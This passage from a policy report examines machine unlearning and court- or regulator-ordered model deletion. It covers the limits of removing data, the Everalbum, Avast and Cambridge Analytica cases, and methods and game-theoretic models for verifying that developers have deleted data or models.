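Removing data may also fail to suppress an output. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on permissively licensed pictures. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because people had taken and licensed their own photographs of the character, for instance at Disney World. Users can also type removed information back into a conversation.

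Surveillance software has the same problem. *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (2026) reports tests on Market-1501, a collection of pedestrian images from surveillance cameras. Models were scored out of 100 on how well they found other pictures of the same person. The original model scored 99.9 on the people whose pictures were supposed to be removed, and every existing unlearning method tested scored at least 98.3. Exact unlearning, which means retraining the model without those pictures, still scored 77.3 because the model had learned from other people how to match pedestrians. Even exact unlearning would therefore do little for someone who wants a camera system to stop finding him.

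The two aims can also conflict. A filter that blocks a person's phone number needs some record of the number, so a company that erases every record of the number may be unable to stop the model from producing it again by chance.

Legal duties depend on more than whether the data was removed. In copyright law, a new image can infringe if it is "substantially similar" to an old one, but no program can reliably decide which images are, and a parody may be lawful even if it is very similar. In a privacy case about Google, the EU's highest court required the company to hide certain search results from users in the EU, but not necessarily to delete the stored information.

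Bogen and colleagues therefore want regulators to state exactly what they want to achieve and to accept reasonable best efforts, since perfect results are unlikely. They also expected little technical progress soon. SHRED suggests this was too pessimistic, at least for removing specific texts. Their main argument doesn't depend on that forecast, though, because it applies even to a model retrained from scratch.

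A developer could also use "best efforts" as an excuse. Suppression is usually much cheaper than removal, so the developer could choose the cheapest method, run an easy test and report success. Regulators would need to set the test themselves, or at least require the developer to show how the method affected neighbouring data and what happened after further training.

### Deleting one person's records

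Suppose a job applicant asks the software firm to delete her CV. If the firm used SISA, it can retrain part of the model for one shard. Otherwise it can leave her CV out when it next trains a model, but that may be too late to meet the legal deadline. California, for example, normally gives businesses 45 days to respond to a deletion request, and up to 90 with an extension.

The firm first has to decide which data are hers. Her CV is easy to find, but a colleague's CV may describe a project they shared, and a former manager's letter may mention her by name. Bogen and colleagues raise the same question about family photographs and pictures in which someone appears in the background.

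If someone complains that a firm used her CV without permission, removing it from the model is a suitable remedy. If she is worried about what the model might tell an employer, removal may not be enough, because the model could still guess at her health from the records of similar people or invent an answer. Hu, Rostami and colleagues asked a model about a fictional author, born on 9 June 1951, whose details it had never seen. It answered that he was born on 12 August 1971. That answer counts as a success in a test of unlearning, but a real person might object to it.

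The firm would also have to search the rest of its system. Many AI products look up documents in a separate database or store notes from earlier conversations. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on such systems, concluded that tests of the model alone can't establish that information is gone from these stores, or that it won't return with a later update. If the applicant's CV is still in the database, the product can show it to an employer even after the firm has retrained the model perfectly.

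### Deleting a stolen dataset

Now suppose that the firm stole 200,000 of its two million CVs from a competitor. If it mixed them in at random, exact unlearning would mean retraining on the other 1.8 million, whether or not the firm used SISA. An approximate method would require less computation, but the Hubble results suggest that it could also damage what the model learned from lawful CVs.

Whether unlearning would satisfy the law depends on how the law defines taint. The definition of unlearning is close to a causal test, since both compare the present situation with one in which the breach never happened. A model that met the definition would contain nothing gained from the stolen CVs. But the FTC's orders cover any model that originated "in whole or in part" from unlawful data. If a firm adjusts its old weights, the resulting model still originated in part from the stolen CVs, however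 well it performs on tests. A SISA system has an advantage because the shards that never contained a stolen CV did not originate from unlawful data.

Unlearning also lets the firm keep everything it has already earned from the model. Copies of what the model learned from the data may survive too. For example, the firm may have used the old model to train a smaller one, which would need separate treatment. *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* describes a method that puts the removed ability in a separate branch of the model. Switching that branch on restores the ability almost completely, so a developer under an order would have to destroy the branch rather than just switch it off.

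A cheap way to remove tainted data would make orders easier to obey but also less of a deterrent. In the earlier example, a company that could train a lawful substitute had a 30% chance of being caught, so deletion cost it $3.3 million on average. If it could unlearn the data for $500,000 and keep selling the product, the average loss would be $150,000. A regulator that wanted to discourage theft would have to add a fine.

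### Undoing a deployment that skipped its assessment

In the imagined city, the police broke the law by using untested face recognition software. Suppose the developer had trained the software only on photographs it was entitled to use. Then the forget set F is empty and R equals S, so the software meets the definition of exact unlearning without any change.

The missing test was never part of the training data. If the police had run it, they might have bought different software, required closer matches, or gone ahead as they did. Changing the weights can't show which would have happened, and it can't undo the 400 searches or the 30 arrests. A court or regulator can still bar the results until someone tests the software, but that doesn't require the developer to remove anything.

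A late test might reveal a flaw that the developer can repair. If the software produces too many false matches for women, the developer might add more photographs of women to the training data or remove photographs labeled with the wrong names. Unlearning could help with the removal, but it would improve only future searches. The police would also need a new accuracy test before using the repaired software, because unlearning often damages abilities that the developer meant to keep.

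## Proving that a model has been deleted or has unlearned

After an order to delete or retrain a model, a regulator usually has only the developer's word that it complied. A copy is easy to hide, since a model with eight billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick.

### Sworn statements and compliance reports

The FTC's order against the photo app company Everalbum shows the usual method. Everalbum had to provide a sworn statement that it had destroyed all "Affected Work Product", the order's term for models built even partly with its users' face data. A year later, it had to send a sworn report describing in detail how it was complying. It also had to keep whatever records were necessary to demonstrate compliance.

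The FTC could then demand more documents within ten days, interview staff who agreed to talk, or send investigators posing as customers. If Everalbum kept a model because of a lawsuit, it had to describe what it had kept and name the legal duty to keep it. These powers could expose a model that the company was still selling, and a manager who knew about a hidden copy would risk prosecution by signing the statement.

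A forgotten copy would be much harder to discover. The order didn't require Everalbum to list its models and where it stored them. It also didn't specify how to delete them or provide for an outside expert to check. If an engineer had left a copy on an old server, an executive could honestly sign a statement that was wrong. Everalbum also didn't have to contact business customers who might have copies.

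In Marketplace's *What does it mean to “destroy” an algorithm?* (2022), an interviewer asked the journalist Kate Kaye how the FTC enforces such orders. "We don't really know," she said, except that companies file compliance reports. According to Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data*, the World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, had asked the agency to make Everalbum's reports public and define its technical terms more fully.

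The order against the antivirus company Avast went further by requiring it to tell everyone who had received browsing data from its subsidiary Jumpshot to delete the data and any models derived from it. But the FTC's *Decision* required Avast only to swear that it had sent these instructions and to pass on the correspondence, including any replies. An independent assessor must also review Avast every two years, using technical tests, and may not rely mainly on what managers say. That would be a good way to check a deletion, but the assessor's job is to review Avast's privacy programme.

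South Korea's regulator publishes overall compliance figures. Asia Business Daily's *Naver, Kakao, Meta and Others Complete Improvements* (2025) reports that 103 of 108 measures due in the first half of 2025 had been carried out or had an implementation plan. For measures issued in the second half, the figure was 211 of 222, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission announced Worldcoin's implementation of corrective orders following inspections* (2026). Both figures count a measure that only has a plan the same as a completed one, and neither report mentions the payment model that Alipay had to destroy.

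### The Cambridge Analytica certificate

Investigators have had one good opportunity to check a deletion certificate against the contents of a company's computers. In April 2017 Alexander Nix, a director of Cambridge Analytica's parent company, certified to Facebook that the company had "permanently deleted and destroyed" the data it had received from a personality quiz app, including any in backup storage, but the certificate did not cover models.

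The ICO (2020), the UK's data protection regulator, later examined seized equipment and interviewed former employees. Staff had searched the servers for the data in early 2016 and deleted what they found. But around the time Nix signed, they were running scripts to delete more of it from linked databases and backups, and emails showed employees trying to work out whether they had deleted everything. Investigators also found data that seemed to come from the company or its supplier in personal Gmail accounts and on various servers.

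The evidence included 42 laptops and other computers, 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents. Some devices were encrypted or damaged. No regulator could investigate on this scale for every order, and the ICO relied on certificates when it told other people to delete the data they held.

### What can outlive a deleted model

Backups are the copies most likely to remain after a model is deleted, because companies make them automatically and may keep them for years. A deletion order normally covers backups, since they are copies of the model, but finding them all is difficult.

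A fine-tuned version of a model has been trained further for a particular purpose, such as recognising faces at airport gates, but keeps most of what the original learned. The order against Everalbum covered any such versions the company held, because it had built them "in part" with the unlawful data. The order would be harder to apply to a customer's own version. It bound Everalbum's successors and anyone who knowingly acted with the company, but that would not usually include a customer who had bought the software in good faith.

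A developer can also train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, a process called distillation. The smaller model never processes the original photographs, so a company could argue that the model wasn't built with them. The Avast order's phrase "derived therefrom" fits such a model better, but an order that names distillation would be safer. Comparing the two models' weights might not reveal the connection, so an inspector would need the training records.

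As with Meta's Llama models, an order can't recall published weights that strangers have already downloaded.

Finally, after a model is deleted, the staff still know how to build it. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021), a pro-business legal group, asked whether the Everalbum order destroyed the company's intellectual property or "merely the implementation of those rights". Kaye told Marketplace that nothing stops a company from building a similar system with lawfully obtained data. This would have been easy for Cambridge Analytica, because the ICO found that it had mostly used free, widely available software. Only a ban on the activity, like Rite Aid's five-year ban on face recognition, can stop a company from using what its staff remember.

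### Testing what a model remembers

A membership test estimates whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Models are often more confident about records they trained on, so the tester compares the model's confidence with that of similar models trained without the record. The tester needs permission to query the model, enough similar data to train the comparison models, and usually access to the probabilities behind the model's answers.

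These tests miss much of the data a model was trained on. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested one of the best methods on a standard collection of small images. When they allowed one false alarm per thousand records, they identified only 8.4% of the training images. Michael Duan and colleagues found in 2024 that membership tests on large language models were barely better than guessing.

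A weak test can still be useful for a large dataset. Suppose the software firm from the earlier example claims to have removed 200,000 stolen CVs, and the regulator tests 1,000 of them with the same error rates as in Carlini's experiment. The test should flag about 84 if the firm did nothing and about one if it retrained properly. But if the firm did nothing, an applicant asking about her own CV would be falsely reassured more than nine times in ten.

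*SMS* (2025) says that any check must at least detect the data before unlearning and stop detecting it afterwards. The regulator therefore needs the original model for comparison, even if the developer is supposed to destroy it. Everalbum's order would have allowed this, because it let the company keep material that a government agency requested.

People can make detection much easier by marking their data in advance. David Sommer and colleagues showed in 2020 that if 5% of users hid a pattern in half of their records before training, 30 queries could establish whether the model still responded to it. The rates of false alarms and misses were both below one in a thousand. But people are unlikely to have marked data that a company takes without asking.

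*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) concludes that no verification method is yet both accurate and widely applicable, and that an unchanged model can pass several tests of its outputs. The paper recommends also examining the signals inside the model as it processes the removed data. This requires access to the weights, and ordinary updates change those signals too, so an inspector must work out which changes came from the unlearning.

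### Checking how the developer trained it

Training records avoid some of these problems. During training, a developer can regularly save copies of the model, along with the data used between copies and the order of that data. An inspector then reruns a few stretches of training and checks that the results match the saved copies. This requires the data, the code, the saved copies and similar hardware. Small differences between computers can prevent an exact match, so the inspector must decide how much difference to accept. There is no standard error rate.

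This works best for exact unlearning methods such as SISA, which splits the training data among separate models. If the developer had to retrain only one of 20 models, an inspector might be able to repeat all of the retraining.

A data provenance log records where each dataset came from and which models used it. An inspector needs access to the company's files to check the log. The company can also give a third party a "hash" of each dataset, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This makes it hard to rewrite the log later. But the log won't reveal a dataset that the company never recorded.

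A developer can use a cryptographic proof to show that the training program produced a particular model from a particular dataset. The developer commits to the dataset and model by hashing them, and the inspector needs only the hashes and the proof, so the data and weights can stay secret. The chance of accepting a false proof can be made negligible, but generating a proof takes far more computing than the training itself. Secure chips that certify what program they ran require less computing, but the inspector has to trust the manufacturer. Neither method can show that the developer has no other copy of the old model.

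*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verification of training data, proof of how a model was trained, and model disgorgement among the field's unsolved problems.

### Auditing as a game

In *Governing AI Forgetting*, Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) ask how thoroughly a developer will make a model unlearn data if a regulator might test the result. The developer chooses ε, the previous section's measure of how far an unlearned model may differ from one retrained without the data. A smaller ε means more thorough removal but a less accurate model. The regulator chooses m, the number of tests. Neither knows the other's choice, and a single failed test counts as a breach.

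In the main version of the model, each test has a chance of e^(−ε) of missing the remaining data. The chance of catching the developer is therefore

D = 1 − e^(−mε).

The developer's payoff is

u(ε) − D × [p + u(ε) − u(ε₀)], where u(ε) = −Gη²/ε.

Here u is the accuracy lost by unlearning, η is the share of the data to remove, and G depends on the model. If caught, the developer pays a fine p and must redo the unlearning to a required level, ε₀.

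The regulator wants fine revenue, cheap inspections and thorough removal. Its payoff is

γ₁ × (pD − mc) − γ₂ × ε,

where c is the cost of a test and the two γs set how much it cares about money and about removal. Because the developer can't see m, the regulator can't influence ε by changing it. Its best choice is therefore to run (1/ε) × ln(pε/c) tests, or none if pε is less than c.

Lin and colleagues prove that the game has exactly one equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side would change alone. Their main result is that when fines are high and there are already many deletion requests, a regulator may do best to test less as requests increase. Removing more data lowers accuracy more, so the developer removes it less thoroughly, which makes the breach easier to detect.

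The table shows the equilibrium for the paper's simulation settings, with a fine of 20, a cost of 1 per test, a required ε of 0.1 and a G of 2,000.

| Share of data to remove | Developer's ε | Number of tests | Chance of a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.084 | 6.2 | 40% |
| 5% | 0.141 | 7.4 | 64% |
| 10% | 0.167 | 7.2 | 70% |
| 25% | 0.176 | 7.1 | 72% |

Testing does fall after 5%, but only slightly. Higher fines make developers unlearn more thoroughly, though each increase has less effect than the last.

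Lin and colleagues also find that the regulator does better if it announces the number of tests in advance. This isn't necessarily better for the people whose data is in the model. A regulator that cares enough about money will announce fewer tests, save on inspections, collect more in fines and accept less thorough removal.

The model assumes that the regulator knows G and η, that its tests are independent and that it always has the best possible test. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that real tests of the same model may make the same mistakes. They checked the accuracy formula on a program that recognises handwritten digits and has 7,850 weights, far fewer than a modern language model.

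The assumption about the best possible test is too generous. The paper also proves that the chance of catching the developer is at most e^ε times the chance of wrongly failing a properly retrained model, plus a negligible amount. If each test has the usual 5% false alarm rate, seven independent tests would fail a properly retrained model about 30% of the time. In the 5% row, they could catch the developer at most about 35% of the time, not 64%. Deterrence depends on the difference between the two risks, which here is at most five percentage points.

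Another problem is that the developer in the first row still has a 40% chance of a penalty, even though it has removed the data more thoroughly than the regulator requires. The game is useful for understanding how each side might respond to the other, but a regulator shouldn't use it to decide how many tests to run.

### Which orders a regulator can verify now

An order to stop using a model is the easiest to check. If the model is in a public product, investigators can record its answers to some unusual questions before the ban, then see whether a supposedly new model gives the same answers. If a police force was using the model, they can examine its search logs and the vendor's bills. They might miss secret use inside a company, and they have to keep checking for as long as the ban lasts.

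A regulator can verify that a model has been destroyed only for the copies it knows about. Inspectors can check the backups and watch staff wipe a server, but they can't prove that nobody has another copy. Sworn statements help because anyone who lies in one risks prosecution. Rewards for whistleblowers could help more, since employees are the most likely to know about a hidden copy.

An inspector can verify partial unlearning if the developer retrained the affected parts exactly and kept records that let the inspector repeat the work. If the developer used an approximate method on a large model, tests can show that the data probably remains, but they can't yet prove that it is gone. A regulator could respond by banning use of the model until the developer proves the removal, since a ban on use is much easier to verify than removal.
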